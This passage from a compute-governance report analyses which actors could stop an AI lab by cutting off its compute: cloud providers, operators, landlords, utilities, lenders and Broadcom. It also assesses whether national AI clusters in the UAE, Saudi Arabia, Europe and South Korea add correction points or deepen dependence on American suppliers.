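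The operator of a developer's own data centre is the closest equivalent to a cloud provider. Fluidstack's staff could presumably cut the power or the network within minutes. But an operator controls only the sites it runs, so more companies could have to refuse service. Suppose Anthropic Direct provided a third of Anthropic's compute, spread evenly over six sites with different operators. To leave Anthropic with less than a tenth of its compute, its four main cloud suppliers and five of the six operators would all have to refuse. If Fluidstack ran all six sites, the number of companies would fall from nine to five.

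Landlords are slower to act because they normally need a breach of the lease and a court order to remove a tenant that pays its rent, and alarm about the tenant's latest model is unlikely to count as a breach. A developer can also replace a landlord fairly easily for future sites, because many companies can put up a building.

A power supplier could stop a site at once, but ordinary American utilities generally have to serve any paying customer in their area. Some of Anthropic's planned sites will have their own gas-fired power plants. Shutting one down would affect only Anthropic, which makes it a more precise tool than anything TSMC or ASML has. But the plant's owner would be giving up its only customer. Under some of the 20-year contracts for these sites, Anthropic has to pay for the compute whether or not it uses it, and also cover all fuel costs. Global Data Center Hub argues that developers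 can finance the plants only because of promises like these.

Lenders have the opposite problem. They can refuse to pay for the next site, but this would take a year or more to affect the lab, and the sites already running would continue. Once they have lent the money, they need the lab to keep earning so that it can repay them. Their contract terms are also mostly triggered by financial trouble. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's chip rent in notes instead of cash. The interest rate is 9% a year, or 13% for notes that Anthropic issues during a breach of the agreement. Since interest is added to the debt every quarter, $1 billion of unpaid rent would grow in five years to $1.56 billion at the lower rate and $1.90 billion at the higher one. The higher rate would make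 a breach expensive, but it would not stop a training run.

Broadcom is the one newcomer with influence over many sites at once, because it supplies chips as well as credit. It could withhold undelivered chips, though it probably cannot quickly disable those already installed. As much as $71 billion of its money could also depend on Anthropic staying in business. That total adds the $42 billion of notes to the debt Broadcom has guaranteed behind the leased TPUs, which Cape Fear Advisors puts at about $29 billion. The total would be lower if the two sums overlap.

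## Allow for national clusters outside China

If American cloud providers refused to serve a lab, the lab could look for computing capacity abroad. Governments in the Gulf, Europe and Asia are backing large AI data centres, partly to depend less on American clouds. Whether these sites would make a lab harder to stop depends on who controls them, and the host country often controls only part of each one.

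### What sovereign compute means

A government has sovereign compute if it can use AI chips and set the rules for them without another country's permission. Few governments apply the term that strictly. CSIS's *Sovereign Cloud–Sovereign AI Conundrum* reports that many governments now want full control of operations and governance as well as local data centres and strong security, and some want majority local ownership. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that a state may be sovereign in some layers of AI technology and depend on foreign suppliers in others.

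A cluster's site, owner, operator and chip supplier can each be national or foreign. The site determines which government can send inspectors or cut the power. The owner decides who may rent the machines. The operator runs them from day to day and can disconnect a customer within minutes. The chip supplier can refuse to send more chips, but normally can't switch off the ones it has sold.

Under international law, a state can claim authority over what happens on its territory and over what its own companies do abroad (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026, *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*). Two governments can therefore claim authority over a data centre in Abu Dhabi with an American operator. The US Cloud Act of 2018, for example, lets American police demand data from American companies wherever they store it, but it doesn't by itself let the government shut down a foreign data centre.

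### Where the clouds keep their AI chips

In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins made the first attempt to map this compute by country. In October 2023 they listed every cloud region of six large providers (Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent). A cloud region is a group of connected data centres that customers can choose by location. They recorded which Nvidia GPUs customers could rent in each region and interviewed ten experts.

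Lehdonvirta and colleagues found 187 cloud regions in 39 countries, but only 101 of them, in 30 countries, offered GPUs. China had 27 of these and the United States had 22, together almost as many as the rest of the world. The newest chip, the H100, was available in eight American regions and one Dutch one. They sorted countries into a "Compute North" with chips suited to training, a "Compute South" with older chips better suited to running models, and a "Compute Desert" with none. The North had 15 countries besides the United States and China, and the South had 13.

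The census counts a region with a few hundred GPUs the same as one with tens of thousands, because cloud providers keep those numbers secret. It also leaves out Google's TPUs and all private clusters. The experts thought the American lead would be larger if the census measured actual quantities. One explained that cloud providers prefer a few very large sites because few customers train advanced models, and that developers elsewhere can send their training to the United States without losing much speed.

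In a later version, *人工智能计算主权* ("AI compute sovereignty"), Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu added three European providers and asked who owned the data centres and who supplied the chips. The nine companies have about 70% of the world market. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, they had 225 regions, of which 132 in 33 countries had AI chips. The EU had 27 of those 132, the United States 26 and China 22, so Europe looks like an equal by number of sites.

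If sovereignty requires a data centre to be in the country and a domestic company to run it, only the United States, China and a handful of European countries qualify. Requiring a domestic chip supplier as well would disqualify most of the European countries, because most of the chips came from Nvidia. Smaller local clouds that the census missed could add a few countries to the list, but not many large clusters.

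### Who runs data centres outside the United States

Richardson and colleagues counted data-centre projects instead of cloud regions. They collected public reports on 775 existing or planned projects, worth $360 billion in total, in 123 countries outside the United States, and recorded each one's operator. American companies operated 18% of the projects, which accounted for 48% of the total value. Among projects meant for AI, those operated by American companies accounted for 56% of the value.

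These figures probably understate the American role, because more than a third of the total value had no identifiable operator. American companies operated about 75% of the value that did. Chinese companies operated 5% of the total value, though Chinese projects are poorly documented. Investment is only a rough measure of compute, and the data end in 2024, before the largest Gulf projects.

Richardson and colleagues see these operators as a complement to export controls, because operators can act on chips already abroad. The same finding means that host countries may pay for a local data centre without gaining control of it.

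### The Emirati campus

In May 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announced a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, the largest outside the United States. The Emirati company G42 leads the project. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reports that G42 is controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the brother of its president. The first phase is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster costing $30 billion. Under the 2025 plan, G42 builds the cluster, Oracle and OpenAI operate it, and Nvidia supplies the chips.

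None of the UAE-US AI campus seems to be running yet. G42's data-centre company, Khazna, has finished two buildings for the first 200 megawatts and is starting to test them, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) adds that Khazna is also about to deliver a separate 100-megawatt AI data centre in Ajman.

In return for the chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's American data centres. In November 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s if it met "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The department didn't say what these were, and the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) urged it to publish them.

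Eight months later Washington removed the AI chip licence requirement for the most important buyers, including the Emirati government, G42, its subsidiary Core42 and American companies in the UAE (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). The UAE also became the first Arab country in the trusted export group A:5 (Ata, 2026, *Major US boost for UAE*). Most EU members, Japan and South Korea already belonged to it. The Commerce Department gave the UAE's help in the war against Iran as one reason for the change.

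MGX, an investment firm backed by the Emirati state, still has to apply for licences, but the department promised to review its applications favourably. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) notes that MGX had made a $2 billion investment using a digital currency from a company linked to President Trump's family. Senator Elizabeth Warren condemned the decision and called for the commerce secretary to testify. Whatever the reasons for the promise, it shows that Washington's licensing decisions depend on more than the risk from AI.

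Iranian attacks in March 2026 damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. Iran later named Stargate UAE as a possible target. The Straits Times reports that the Emirati authorities now expect to spread the project's later phases over several sites, build some underground and perhaps put the most sensitive facilities inside mountains. G42 says the work is going as planned. Underground sites would be safer from missiles but harder for outsiders to find and monitor.

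### Saudi Arabia's Humain

Humain belongs to the Public Investment Fund, Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. It plans more than 6 gigawatts of data center capacity, and in September 2026 it was trying to raise an initial $2.5 billion from investors, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). At Stargate UAE's cost per gigawatt, 6 gigawatts would cost $180 billion, so the $2.5 billion would pay for less than 1.5% of that.

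Humain and DataVolt have started building the first 100 megawatts of a 1.5-gigawatt campus on the Red Sea, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that Humain added 84 megawatts to its agreement with Nvidia in October, including 50 for an American customer it didn't name. It is unclear how much capacity Humain already has running.

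Humain has also announced plans for about 600,000 Nvidia GPUs, along with chips from AMD and Qualcomm, according to Particle.news' *U.S. Clears Nvidia AI Chip Exports to Saudi Humain and UAE's G42*. The licence it received in November 2025 covers the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s, about 6% of that number. The July rule applied only to the UAE, so Humain presumably still needs American permission for most of the chips.

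### Europe and South Korea

The EU calls its planned clusters AI gigafactories. In 2025 the European Commission described sites with about 100,000 advanced AI chips each, funded jointly by companies and public bodies. In November 2026 its president, Ursula von der Leyen, said Europe planned seven of them for about €30 billion, according to Xinhua. That is roughly €4.3 billion per site. Buyers have paid $43,000 for an Nvidia B300. At that price, 100,000 chips would use up most of a site's money before it covered buildings or power, so some sites may have to start smaller.

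Europe's public machines are much smaller. Jupiter, a German supercomputer that opened in 2025, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, each roughly equal to an H100. In 2024 Lehdonvirta and colleagues suggested that LUMI, a Finnish supercomputer with 11,912 AMD chips, might be a serious alternative to the big clouds. By Epoch AI's measure, LUMI equals about 2,300 H100s, less than 1% of the GPT-6 Astra run.

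South Korea is the Asian country where national companies have the largest role. In October 2025 Nvidia announced that it would supply more than 260,000 GPUs there. The government would get 50,000; Samsung, SK and Hyundai would get up to 50,000 each; and the internet company Naver would get 60,000. Korean companies would own and run most of these clusters, but it is unclear how many of the chips are in operation. Richardson and colleagues had already found more than $10 billion of projects in South Korea with no identifiable American or Chinese operator.

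| Cluster | Owner | Operator | Chip supplier | American licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE | G42 | Oracle and OpenAI | Nvidia | Not needed since July 2026 |
| Humain | Saudi sovereign wealth fund | Humain and partners | Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm | Needed, with security and reporting terms |
| EU gigafactories | Companies and public bodies | Not yet known | Not yet known, probably mostly Nvidia | Not needed in most member states |
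| South Korea | Government and Korean companies | Mostly Korean companies | Nvidia | Not needed |

A data centre that rents a large amount of compute to Chinese companies needs a licence for new chips under the November 2026 rule, even where the table lists "not needed".

### Could any of them train a frontier model?

To compare these clusters with a lab, we have to convert megawatts into chips. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre draws about twice as much power as its chips alone. Each GPU in Nvidia's GB300 systems draws up to 1.4 kilowatts, so the first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi have room for about

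200,000 kW ÷ (2 × 1.4 kW) ≈ 71,000 GPUs

At 2.5 H100-equivalents each, this comes to about 180,000. The table's figures for the other clusters rest on the same assumptions. The last column shows how long one developer using the whole of each cluster would take to perform 10²⁶ operations, based on Heim and colleagues' estimate that 60,000 H100s would take 90 days.

| Cluster | Status | H100-equivalents | Share of OpenAI's compute, end of 2025 | Days for 10²⁶ operations |
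|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jupiter | Running | 24,000 | 1% | 225 |
| UAE, first 200 MW | In testing | 180,000 | 10% | 30 |
| UAE, first 1 GW | Partly built | 900,000 | 52% | 6 |
| Humain, licensed chips | Running share unclear | 88,000 | 5% | 61 |
| Humain, 600,000 GPUs | Planned | 1.5 million | 86% | 4 |
| One EU gigafactory | Planned | 250,000 | 14% | 22 |
| South Korean government | Running share unclear | 125,000 | 7% | 43 |

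No single cluster here that is running or in testing could match the Astra run, which used at least 250,000 H100-equivalents. OpenAI probably also has about three times as much compute now as at the end of 2025, which would make the shares in the table smaller. But a national cluster can be far smaller than a lab's fleet and still be big enough for a dangerous project. Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations for most of the models it released in 2026, and the Emirati buildings could perform that many in a month once they have their chips.

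Most of these clusters will have many users. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, says Stargate UAE will be able to connect every Emirati government agency and business to the best AI models, which means running models rather than training them. A lab would also need its researchers, data and software at the site. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* finds that governments in the Gulf, the EU and the Indo-Pacific plan far more than they can put into operation, because many projects lack clear funding and technical expertise.

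### Do national clusters add correction points?

National clusters can make a lab harder to stop by adding an operator and a government that have to agree to stop it, but only if the new site's operator is independent. Blocking a lab requires closing every adequate site it could use, though any one of several actors may be able to close a particular site.

Stargate UAE involves Oracle, which is already one of OpenAI's main suppliers. If Oracle refused to serve OpenAI in both Texas and Abu Dhabi, the Abu Dhabi site would not add to the number of cloud companies that had to refuse. The American government could also still act through Oracle. But OpenAI helps run the site, so Oracle might need G42's help to shut OpenAI out.

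A site run by Humain or Naver, by contrast, would add another operator that could refuse a lab. Humain planned a data centre of roughly 500 megawatts with xAI, now SpaceXAI, as its first customer. By the calculation above, that is about 450,000 H100-equivalents, almost enough for two Astra runs. If SpaceXAI could use all of them, anyone trying to stop it through its data centres would need both Humain and SpaceX to refuse. They might also need the Saudi government's cooperation, because the US government can't give orders to Humain as directly as it can to an American cloud provider. The seven gigafactories could add up to seven more operators, if each had a different one and all were willing to accept a lab that others had refused.

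Host governments can also close sites. Lehdonvirta and colleagues suggest that countries in the Compute North could require an audit before anyone trains a model on their territory. This would be a useful check on projects there, but a lab could move its training to a country with looser rules. The more countries there are to choose from, the more likely the lab is to find one, just as a joint refusal by cloud providers can fail if one of them keeps selling.

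The clusters may also increase the number of labs. A government that pays for a large cluster will probably want a national company to train models on it. Every new lab is another developer to persuade, but it buys its chips from the same few companies. National clusters could therefore weaken the case for acting through cloud providers and strengthen the case for acting through TSMC.

### Or do they deepen dependence?

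The opposite view is that these projects tie more countries to American technology. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* examined what Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI sell to governments that want more control. The products increase local control over data and computers, but they often rearrange a country's dependence instead of reducing it. CIO Dive reports from the same study that a government that builds on Nvidia's products, for example, would find it costly to switch to AMD or Intel.

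The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI and the European Union's Digital-Sovereignty Trap* (2026) goes further, arguing that only one supply chain for frontier compute currently exists. It therefore advises Europe to build data centres faster and strengthen its position within the Western system of controls, rather than exclude foreign providers. China's chips are an exception to the claim of a single supply chain, but they are currently too scarce to equip many foreign clusters.

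South Korea is an example of mutual dependence. Its clusters need Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia's chips need memory from SK Hynix and Samsung. The US government would therefore have to consider the risk of retaliation before cutting off South Korea. That risk would be lower with the UAE.

### If Washington withdrew its permission

The strength of this dependence is determined by what would happen after a cut-off. New deliveries would stop first. The Commerce Department could refuse Humain further licences, but for G42 it would now have to change the rule. It can do that quickly, as it showed when it restricted Nvidia's H20 and reversed itself within three months.

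Most of the chips already in place would keep working, but some would break. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, faults in the GPUs or their memory interrupted the run 220 times in 54 days. If every fault had ruined a chip, about 9% of the chips would have failed in a year, though many faults probably needed only a repair or a restart. Even at a 9% annual failure rate, the first Emirati buildings would still have about 83% of their compute after two years without replacements, enough to perform 10²⁶ operations in 36 days.

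Losing software support could cause trouble before the chips wear out. Basic programs already on the machines would probably keep running, but the operator might lose security updates, management tools and access to the engineers who fix difficult faults. Washington's wording of an export ban would determine whether it also stopped Nvidia from servicing chips already installed.

An American operator leaving would have the fastest effect. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU imposed sanctions on it. Nayara lost access to its email and other tools even though it was an Indian company working in India. Microsoft restored the services about a week later, after Nayara went to court in Delhi. An operator's refusal can take effect immediately in another country, but that country's courts may reverse it.

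G42 might be able to do more than go to court, since it owns the buildings in Abu Dhabi. If Oracle left, the Emirati government could order G42 to keep the machines running with its own engineers. The government would then be giving up future American chips, and probably military support, to protect one project. That seems unlikely while the UAE still wants to add several gigawatts of capacity, but more likely once it has all the chips it needs.

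For now, the evidence favours the view that national clusters deepen dependence. The largest ones are mostly unbuilt, they need chips from American designers, and American companies play a large part in running them. The other view would gain support if a non-American operator had 250,000 H100-equivalents running and accepted a lab that American clouds had refused, or if a host government kept a site working after its American operator left. A national cluster that used Chinese chips would be even stronger evidence, because neither Nvidia nor Washington could block the supply of replacement chips.
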